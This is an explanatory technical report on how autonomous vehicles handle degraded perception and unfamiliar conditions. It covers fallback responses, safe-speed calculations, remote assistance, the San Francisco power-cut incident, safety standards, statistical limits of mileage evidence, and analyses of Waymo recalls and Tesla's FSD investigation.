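| Slow down | Detection still works, but only at a shorter range | A driver behind may react too late, and the model may steer badly at low speed |
| Leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead | Results arrive late, or speed estimates are poor | Other drivers cut in, and the gap doesn't help with a pedestrian who steps out from the side |
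| Ask a remote person | The vehicle can wait safely, and a person can answer the question from its images | Nobody answers, or the answer is out of date |
| Seek a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop in a safe place | The vehicle cannot continue safely | The vehicle stops in a live lane |

A vehicle often needs several of these responses at once. For example, the camera-lidar detector CMT lost nearly half its score when it used only its cameras, so a vehicle that loses its lidar should slow down as well as rely on its cameras.

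More disruptive responses should require stronger evidence. A monitor that raises one false alarm every ten hours may be acceptable on a single shuttle, but across a fleet of 1,000 it raises 100 an hour. Passengers may hardly notice if each alarm only slows the vehicle for a few seconds, but false alarms that stop vehicles in traffic create a hazard.

### Safe speed from sight distance

Let S be the distance within which the system reliably detects anything it could hit. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, the vehicle can stop in time if its stopping distance is at most S:

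v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ S

Solving for the highest safe speed gives

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aS)

With t = 0.5 s and a = 5 m/s², a vehicle that can see 30 m ahead can safely drive at up to 15 m/s (54 km/h), and one that can see 15 m ahead can drive at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h). Halving the sight distance lowers the safe speed by only a third because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The next table shows the effect of a longer reaction time.

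| Reaction time t | 15 m of sight | 30 m of sight | 60 m of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10.0 m/s | 15.0 m/s | 22.1 m/s |
| 1 s | 8.2 m/s | 13.0 m/s | 20.0 m/s |
| 2 s | 5.8 m/s | 10.0 m/s | 16.5 m/s |

The reaction time includes the perception delay, the time the tracker needs to confirm an object and the time the brakes need to build up force, so a lower input rate also lowers the safe speed. If the tracker needs three detections, dropping from 20 to 5 frames per second adds 0.3 s, which lowers the safe speed from 15 to 13.8 m/s when the vehicle can see 30 m ahead. A wet road can have a larger effect. Reducing the deceleration to 3 m/s² lowers the safe speed from 15 to 12 m/s.

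S should be the distance at which the vehicle can detect the hardest object that matters, such as a child in dark clothing. If a parked van could hide a child, S extends only to the edge of the van. The formula assumes that the obstacle is stationary. On a road too narrow for two vehicles to pass, an oncoming vehicle also needs room to stop, so each can use only half of S.

A vehicle that enters a fog bank may already be going too fast. Suppose its sight distance drops from 30 to 15 m while it is driving at 15 m/s. If a stationary car is 15 m ahead, the vehicle travels 7.5 m before it starts braking, and it hits the car at 12 m/s. To prevent this, the operator has to lower the speed before the vehicle reaches the fog, using weather reports or warnings from other vehicles.

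In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an existing driving model a range-based speed limit and a method for correcting its planned path. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and the driving score rose from 42.26 to 55.89. These figures don't separate the effect of the speed limit from that of the path correction.

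Slowing down can also put a learned driving policy at speeds it wasn't trained on, as with the model cars that crashed when they drove more slowly than in training. The developer should therefore include the reduced speeds in the training data and the closed-loop tests.

The gap needed to the vehicle ahead depends on the same quantities. If both vehicles are driving at 10 m/s, and the one ahead brakes at 8 m/s² while the shuttle can brake at only 5 m/s², the shuttle needs a gap of at least 8.75 m with a reaction time of 0.5 s and 13.75 m with 1 s.

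### Where to stop

The safest place to stop is usually out of traffic, but getting there takes more perception than stopping in the lane. To pull over, the vehicle has to find a free space, check for cyclists beside it and judge the traffic behind. A vehicle that has lost only its forward camera may still manage this with its other sensors, but one that has lost most of its view may have to brake in its lane, where it could be hit from behind or block an ambulance.

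The vehicle needs a stopping path before anything fails. If it is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop once braking starts, so it should always store a path at least that long, checked while its input was still good. A longer stored path may let it clear a junction or a rail crossing before stopping. The path goes out of date quickly, though, because a pedestrian can walk onto it within a second or two.

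### Planning when models disagree

A vehicle can also choose a path that still looks acceptable if its model is wrong. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, introduced an influential way to do this. They trained several models on different random samples of the same expert driving. Given the sensor input x, each model k estimates q_k(y|x), which measures how likely an expert would be to drive path y. The models tend to agree on familiar scenes, so the method uses their disagreement as a warning:

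u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y|x)]

To choose a path, the vehicle can maximise either the worst score that any model gives it or the average score:

Worst case: y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y|x)

Average: y* = argmax_y (1/K) Σ_k log q_k(y|x)

where K is the number of models. Suppose a lorry blocks the road at an unfamiliar junction, and three models give these invented scores, where higher is better.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst | Average |
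|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | −6 |
| Pass on the right | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −6 |
| Slow down behind the lorry | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | −3.3 |

A vehicle using only model 1 would pass on the left, although the other two models rate that path as very unlikely. With either rule, the vehicle would slow down instead.

Filos and colleagues trained their models in one simulated town and tested them on unusual turns, hills and roundabouts, none of which had appeared in training. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the car reached its destination without an infraction.

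| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic model | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Planning for the worst case doubled the success rate on roundabouts, but the car still failed more than half the time. If none of the models has learned to drive a roundabout, choosing cautiously among their suggestions can't make up for that. In another version, the car asked an expert whenever the models' disagreement exceeded a threshold, then learned from the answer. Success rose with the number of answers, but the expert was the simulator's autopilot, which could respond at once. The researchers measured the warning signal four seconds before each crash, which would leave a remote person very little time to respond.

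*Mimir* (2025) points out that training several models makes such a system much more expensive to deploy. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using one model that turns random noise into 128 possible paths for each frame. The software calculates the speed each path implies and brakes if the variance of these speeds exceeds a threshold. The system ran at 29 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, compared with 33 for the model it was based on.

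In two simulated towns that were not in the training data, the braking rule reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre and raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1. Scores varied by 4 to 5 points between repeated evaluations, so the gain could be due to chance. On longer routes with denser traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car ran out of time more often and its driving score fell slightly. All 128 paths come from the same trained network, so they can all be wrong in the same way. They can also differ in a familiar scene because another driver is unpredictable. Of the 100 most uncertain moments, 83 involved other road users.

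*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned planner with a rule-based one. Each proposes a path, and a shared check rejects any path on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds. The software scores the remaining paths and picks the best. If none remain, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². Across 1,118 simulated scenarios, each planner alone caused 25 at-fault collisions and the combination caused 16. Part of this reduction may come from harder emergency braking, since the original planners braked at 4.05 m/s². On a separate set of unfamiliar scenarios, the combination scored 54.1 out of 100, compared with 44.1 for the better planner alone.

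A check of this kind relies on the list of objects it receives, so it will approve a path through a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), rejecting unsafe paths substantially reduced collisions but slightly lowered task success, because only a cautious fallback remained. When the system also restored missed road users to the list and removed false detections, both safety and task success improved.

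### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network, which requires continuous, current video. In remote assistance, the vehicle sends a person a question, such as whether a road is closed, and continues to drive itself. Waymo uses remote assistance, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle remotely.

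Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the vehicle and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. Companies say the vehicle ignores dangerous advice from the assistant. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven US companies in 2026, reports that a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. A vehicle that asks for help because its perception is unreliable may also be unable to recognise bad advice.

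Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, tested whether ordinary mobile networks are fast enough for remote driving. They drove a test car around three loops in Minneapolis about 70 times while it sent sensor data to a nearby data centre and received driving commands. The industry aims for delays of at most 100 ms for sensor data and 20 ms for commands. People can generally steer with video delays below 100 ms, but steering becomes nearly impossible above 500 ms.

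| Data | Measured delay |
|---|---|
| One camera, original video | 29% of frames took more than 100 ms |
| One camera, strong compression | 0.5% of frames took more than 100 ms |
| Three cameras, compressed | 4% or 13% of frames took more than 100 ms, depending on the streaming software |
| 64-beam lidar | Median of about 6 s |
| 64-beam lidar, reduced to one point per 50 cm cube | Median of 2 s |
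| Commands to the car | Median of 17 ms, with 64% arriving within 20 ms |

Sending pictures was harder than sending commands. One compressed camera stream usually worked, but late frames came in groups. When network capacity dropped during one drive, the delay rose from 0.1 to 4 s, enough time for a car at 10 m/s to travel 40 m. Periods of low capacity could last more than 30 s. Delays also rose when the car switched between base stations, and during turns it sometimes switched back and forth within seconds. When two vehicles streamed lidar data at the same time, the median delay more than doubled.

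Remote assistance tolerates more delay if the vehicle is standing still. Waymo told Senator Markey that its median one-way delay was about 150 ms from US centres and 250 ms from abroad, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*. A delay of 250 ms hardly matters for a question about a closed road, but it matters more if the answer is "the junction is clear", because a cyclist may have arrived since the camera took the picture.

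### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of busy assistants equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours that each one takes. If 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once every two hours and each request takes one minute, then

1,000 × 0.5 × 1/60 = 8.3

assistants are busy on average. Requests don't arrive evenly, so the operator needs more than nine people on duty. With standard assumptions about random arrivals and handling times, vehicles would wait more than a minute on average with 9 assistants and about three seconds with 12.

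If an unusual condition makes each vehicle request help six times an hour, 1,000 moving vehicles would make 6,000 requests an hour. Answering them all would take 100 assistants, but the 12 on duty can answer only 720 an hour. The queue grows as vehicles stop to wait for help. Waiting vehicles make no new requests, so the queue levels off when only about 120 vehicles are still driving. Each request then waits more than an hour.

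Waymo (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, including the team that responds to incidents. If every request took one minute, 70 assistants could answer 1.4 requests per vehicle per hour. That may be ample on a normal day, but it leaves little spare capacity for an event in which a large part of the fleet needs help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Dark lights had become far more common for hundreds of cars at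 once, though they looked the same as before.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, the first lights failed around noon, requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, totaling at least 53 hours. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

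Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another car held up a public transport vehicle for 41. The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold.

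Waymo's account and the city's differ in places. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable problems with dark traffic lights in the first hours, but at about 2:20 pm firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so refusing new passengers did not quickly clear the streets.

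According to Fortune (2025), Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. The evidence largely supports him, since the cars crossed thousands of dark junctions. But the system was designed to make cars wait in the road until somebody answered. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis blocked others, which is hard to resolve if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent.

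Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings, so Waymo needs to show that its cars cross safely without it. The change won't help with an earthquake or a flood, because those would raise different questions. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and agreed that it relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars.

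The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. In one such exercise, the shuttle's operator would have every vehicle request help within the same ten minutes. The operator would measure the longest wait and check what each shuttle does when nobody answers. For example, a shuttle that hasn't reached the junction could pull over after 30 seconds, but one already inside it would need a checked path out.

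## Deciding whether the evidence supports deployment

Before the imaginary shuttle carries passengers without a person at the wheel, a reviewer has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The reviewer may work for a regulator, an insurer, the town or the operator, and usually can't repeat the developer's tests. The table lists six documents to ask for, each with an example of a weak answer.

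| Document | What it should contain | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Roads, speeds, weather and light, and events such as roadworks or police directing traffic | "Urban roads in normal weather" |
| Input specification | Limits on frame interval, delay, resolution, sensor layout and object size, with a test result for each limit | Limits copied from the sensor's data sheet |
| Results per condition | Missed objects and false alarms for each combination of light, weather and town, with the number of separate scenes | One mAP for the whole test set |
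| Monitor tests | False alarms per hour, and the share of detector errors flagged in conditions not used for tuning | A high score for recognising unusual images |
| Fallback tests | Closed-loop runs of every response, including a request for help that nobody answers | A description of the responses |
| Plan for changes | The tests to repeat after each change of software, sensor or route, and the person who can halt the service | "We test every release thoroughly" |

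The reviewer should also check that the documents agree with each other. If the operating domain includes light rain at night, the results should include a row for those conditions. If the input specification allows a delay of 150 ms, the developer should have run the braking tests with that delay.

### What three standards require

Three standards cover most of this list, but none sets a failure rate that every vehicle has to meet.

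ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed. If a detector misses a pedestrian in low sun, the standard calls the detector's weakness a functional insufficiency and the low sun a triggering condition. The developer has to search for such conditions, estimate the risk, improve the design or restrict its use, and test again. They also have to set a target for the remaining risk and give evidence that unknown hazardous situations are rare enough. After release, they continue the search using data from vehicles in service.

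ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive written requirements for their training and test data from the safety requirements, check the data against those written requirements, and analyse how gaps or wrong labels could cause harm. For example, if the shuttle has to detect wheelchair users at night, its developer should have specified how many night recordings of wheelchair users the data needs and how varied they must be.

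UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The developer must work through long lists of possible hazards, including degraded sensors, objects outside the trained classes, and training data that doesn't represent the operating domain. An independent assessor then reviews the case. The developer must also define indicators that show when an assumption is wrong. For example, if the shuttle's safety case assumes one day of snow a year, a third day of snow should trigger a review.

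These standards mainly govern how a developer works and argues. A developer could follow all three and still have a detector that performs too poorly in a particular town, so the reviewer also needs the test results.

### Rules in the UN, the EU and the US

UN Regulation No. 157 has been in force since 2021. Countries that apply it can approve systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver remains available to take over. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The regulation doesn't cover driverless taxis. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it for a vote in June. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in service. Countries start applying UN regulations at different times, so the reviewer has to check which ones apply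 to the shuttle.

In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, including shuttles on fixed routes. The manufacturer has to describe the operating domain, submit a safety assessment, pass tests and report on the vehicles' safety once they are in service. As adopted in 2022, the regulation allowed only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of one type per year. Member states still decide where the vehicles may drive.

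The US does not require federal approval before a driverless car goes into service. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the existing safety standards, which contain little about automated perception. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. States can require permits, and California used this power in November 2026 to bar Waymo from the state's freeways. Much of the detailed public evidence about US fleets therefore comes from investigations opened after something has gone wrong.

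### The limit of failure-free distance

Developers often point to a long distance without a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of none in n km is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when

λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system drives n km without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per km. One million km without a failure gives a bound of 3 per million km. If failures occur, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 after one, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

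If 1% of the million km was in snow, the upper bound on the failure rate in snow, based on those 10,000 km, is 3 per 10,000 km. In a town where 10% of the driving is in snow, failures in snow alone could then reach 3 per 100,000 km of total driving, which is ten times the bound for the whole record.

The same calculation shows why the shuttle's developer can't rely on distance alone. If the town accepts at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 km in any condition, the developer needs 300,000 failure-free km in each condition. If 2% of the driving is on rainy nights, the shuttles would have to drive 15 million km in ordinary service to cover 300,000 km on rainy nights. Twenty shuttles that each drive 100 km a day would take about 20 years.

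The town could approve the shuttle but exclude rainy nights at first, while the developer makes extra test drives in those conditions. The developer could also count events more common than crashes, such as detecting a pedestrian too late for normal braking. These events give a usable estimate much sooner, but the reviewer needs evidence that they predict crashes.

Real failures also cluster, which weakens the bound. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo, lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones on only three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. A fleet can drive for weeks without meeting a condition that makes many of its cars fail at once, such as the San Francisco power cut. For such failures, the number of different roadworks a fleet has passed is better evidence than the number of kilometres it has driven.

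### When old distance still counts

The 3/n bound assumes that the system stays the same, but developers change their software often, and a single release can introduce a fault. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused a fault only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. When some cars were stopped or stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights, the new software classified them as blocking the bus, and they drove on. The distance driven before that release therefore provided no evidence about this fault.

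A reviewer can test how much a claim depends on old distance by giving each old kilometre a weight w between 0 and 1. Without failures, the bound becomes

3 / (w × n_old + n_new)

Suppose the shuttle's developer has driven 1,000,000 km with the old software and 50,000 km with the new. If the old distance counts fully (w = 1), the bound is 2.9 failures per million km. It rises to 20 at w = 0.1 and 60 at w = 0. The mileage records can't determine w, so the developer has to justify it by comparing the old and new systems. The table gives ways to do this.

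| What changed | What old distance can still support | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction or planning software | Detection, if the new version reports the same objects when it replays old recordings | Closed-loop runs of situations where the two versions choose differently |
| Camera or lidar | Planning, if the new sensors give an equally good list of objects | Recordings from both sets of sensors on the same vehicle |
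| City | Conditions that both cities share, after reweighting by exposure | Tests of whatever is new, such as snow or different signs |

Waymo's old recordings of school buses would have been useful in such a comparison. If the company had run the August release in simulation on many earlier encounters, some of the cars would probably have driven on too early.

### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

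Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's researchers explained the method in an earlier comparison, published in 2025. They calculated the number of crashes per mile over 56.7 million driverless miles. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes and distances driven in the same cities, and corrected for unreported crashes and for the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury was 85% lower. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare.

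The comparison with human drivers depends on the benchmark. Police records omit many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many. The average human driver also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so beating that average doesn't prove that the system is safer than a sober driver in a new car. Fleets have still driven too few miles to compare death rates reliably. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, a fleet would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

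The reductions are so large that the choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain them all. They are good evidence about the average risk of a crash in the cities and conditions where the cars drove. However, the average combines many software versions and is weak evidence about rare conditions. It also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as the entries into closed freeway lanes that led to Waymo's November recall, none of which caused a collision.

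### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a more detailed stage, on 18 March 2026. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

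Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It added software to detect degraded camera images and warn the driver, but NHTSA found that this software had warned drivers too late or not at all. NHTSA reviewed Tesla's responses and found further crashes in which the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla thinks an update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It started work on that update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

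The latest official step is a letter from NHTSA to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, with a reply due by 12 August. The letter describes a 2024 update that changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested how well drivers notice the new version. It also asks Tesla to justify public statements, including one that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the driver must supervise and that the system does not make the car autonomous. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but it is not a finding that the vehicles are defective.

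Several of NHTSA's questions would suit any review of a perception system. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training, validation and test data for the warning software. It requests the software's correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the distance at which the cameras can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the system then missed more real hazards.

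In its request, NHTSA asks for the monthly distance driven with the system, but not for the distance driven in poor visibility. Without the second figure, nobody can calculate a crash rate for fog or glare and compare it with the rate in clear weather or with that of human drivers in the same conditions.

### Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall usually means a software change and a public filing. It filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

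| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on before a stopped school bus had finished loading or unloading | 3,067 | New software, installed by 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions by weather and place, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software and operational changes |
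| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet, so the cars stay off freeways |
| November 2026 | Did not respond properly to a person directing traffic | 4,488 | New software, installed by 6 November 2026 |

In the first freeway incident, in April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' information about closures. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June.

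The June remedy improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its checks for planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

Eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars drove into a coned-off lane a few days later. Rivers dates these entries to 9 November and reports that another Waymo drove onto the shoulder the next day to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.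 It filed the recall on 19 November. The company was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The public documents don't explain why the June remedy was not enough. It may have worked only for the kinds of closure Waymo had already seen, or it may have made errors rarer without removing them. The June recall covered only cars with the fifth-generation system. At the time, no other Waymo cars could use freeways without a driver. The November recall also covers the sixth generation, so Waymo does not think the fault is limited to its older sensors.

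A few days without an incident after an update would have proved little. Eight incidents in 37 days is about 0.22 a day. At that rate, even if the 6 November update had changed nothing, there was a 52% chance of no incident in the next three days. With the same amount of freeway driving, Waymo would have needed 14 days without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen, and longer than that because incidents cluster.

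The school-bus remedy may also have failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. NHTSA is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

### Changed input, perception error or planning error?

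A failure in an unusual situation doesn't prove that distribution shift caused it. The next table separates three questions for each case, using only the public evidence.

| Case | Was the input unlike the training data? | Did perception fail? | Did prediction or planning fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla in poor visibility | Images were degraded, but the share of such images in training is unknown | Yes, in crashes where the system lost or never detected the vehicle ahead | Unknown |
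| School buses before the remedy | No sign of it, since the software had changed | No sign of it, since the cars were yielding to the bus | Yes |
| School buses after the remedy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Flooded road | Possibly, since deep water on a road is rare | The car detected the water but may have misjudged its depth | Probably, since it drove on at reduced speed |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | Unknown | Yes, the cars did not recognise the signs | Unknown |
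| Cones in the Bay Area | Unknown | Possibly | Possibly |
| Closed lanes, October and November | Unknown | Probably | Possibly |
| Officer directing traffic | Unknown | Possibly, since something briefly hid the officer | Possibly |

The flooded-road entry is based on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, and slowed down but did not stop. Retraining the detector to find more water would not fix that, although a better estimate of depth might help. Waymo first responded by narrowing the operating domain so that its cars avoided fast roads with a high risk of flooding.

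In its filing, Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Wilkins quotes the November filing as referring to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that perception played a part. In the incident with the officer, a car followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view, and then had a collision. The tracker may have deleted the officer's track, or the planner may have stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of sight.

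### Replaying a failure

If the shuttle drives into a closed lane, for example, an operator can separate these causes by rerunning the vehicle's log and correcting one component at a time. The log records the vehicle's sensor data, internal outputs and commands.

1. Replay the log with the same software version and the original timing. If the shuttle doesn't enter the lane again, the replay is missing something. A faster computer, for example, can hide a failure that an overloaded processor caused.
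2. Correct the input alone. If frames arrived late, deliver them on time. If glare washed out the cones, use a recording of the same place without glare.
3. Restore the original input and correct perception alone. People label the cones, signs and lane boundaries, and the software passes these labels to the planner in place of the detector's output.
4. Restore the original perception and correct the prediction of what other road users will do.
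5. Restore the original prediction and correct the planner alone, for example by giving closed lanes a higher priority.
6. Correct the components in pairs, in case one correction is not enough.

Once a correction changes the shuttle's path, the operator has to continue in a closed-loop simulator that also lets other road users react.

The invented results below are for ten entries into closed lanes in which the input was normal and the prediction was correct.

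| Perception | Planner | Entries in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 10 |
| Corrected | Original | 4 |
| Original | Corrected | 7 |
| Corrected | Corrected | 0 |

Correcting perception alone prevents six of the ten failures, and correcting the planner alone prevents three. An operator who only retrained the detector would therefore still have four failures, even with a perfect detector. If the six and the three don't overlap, the tenth failure needs both corrections. But the same failure could be counted in both groups, so the reviewer should ask for the result for each failure as well as the totals.

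Replaying the log with perfect labels can overstate perception's role in a failure. A planner should cope with small errors in a cone's position, so the operator should also replay the log with perception errors of the usual size. An end-to-end model may have no list of objects to correct. The operator can then change only the input, for example by adding clearer cones to the images, which gives weaker evidence about what went wrong inside the model.

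If perception failed, the operator still has to find out whether distribution shift was the reason. The operator can compare the detector's error rate on closures like those in the training data with its rate on unfamiliar ones, such as closures with wider gaps between cones. If it fails equally often on both, the detector is weak in general. If it fails mainly on the unfamiliar closures, the operator can add recordings of some of them to the training data and test on others at different sites. A clear improvement there would be good evidence that missing training data caused the errors. Before asking to return to the freeway, the operator should then replay the original failures with the new version and run it in closed loop on closures absent from both the old and new training data.
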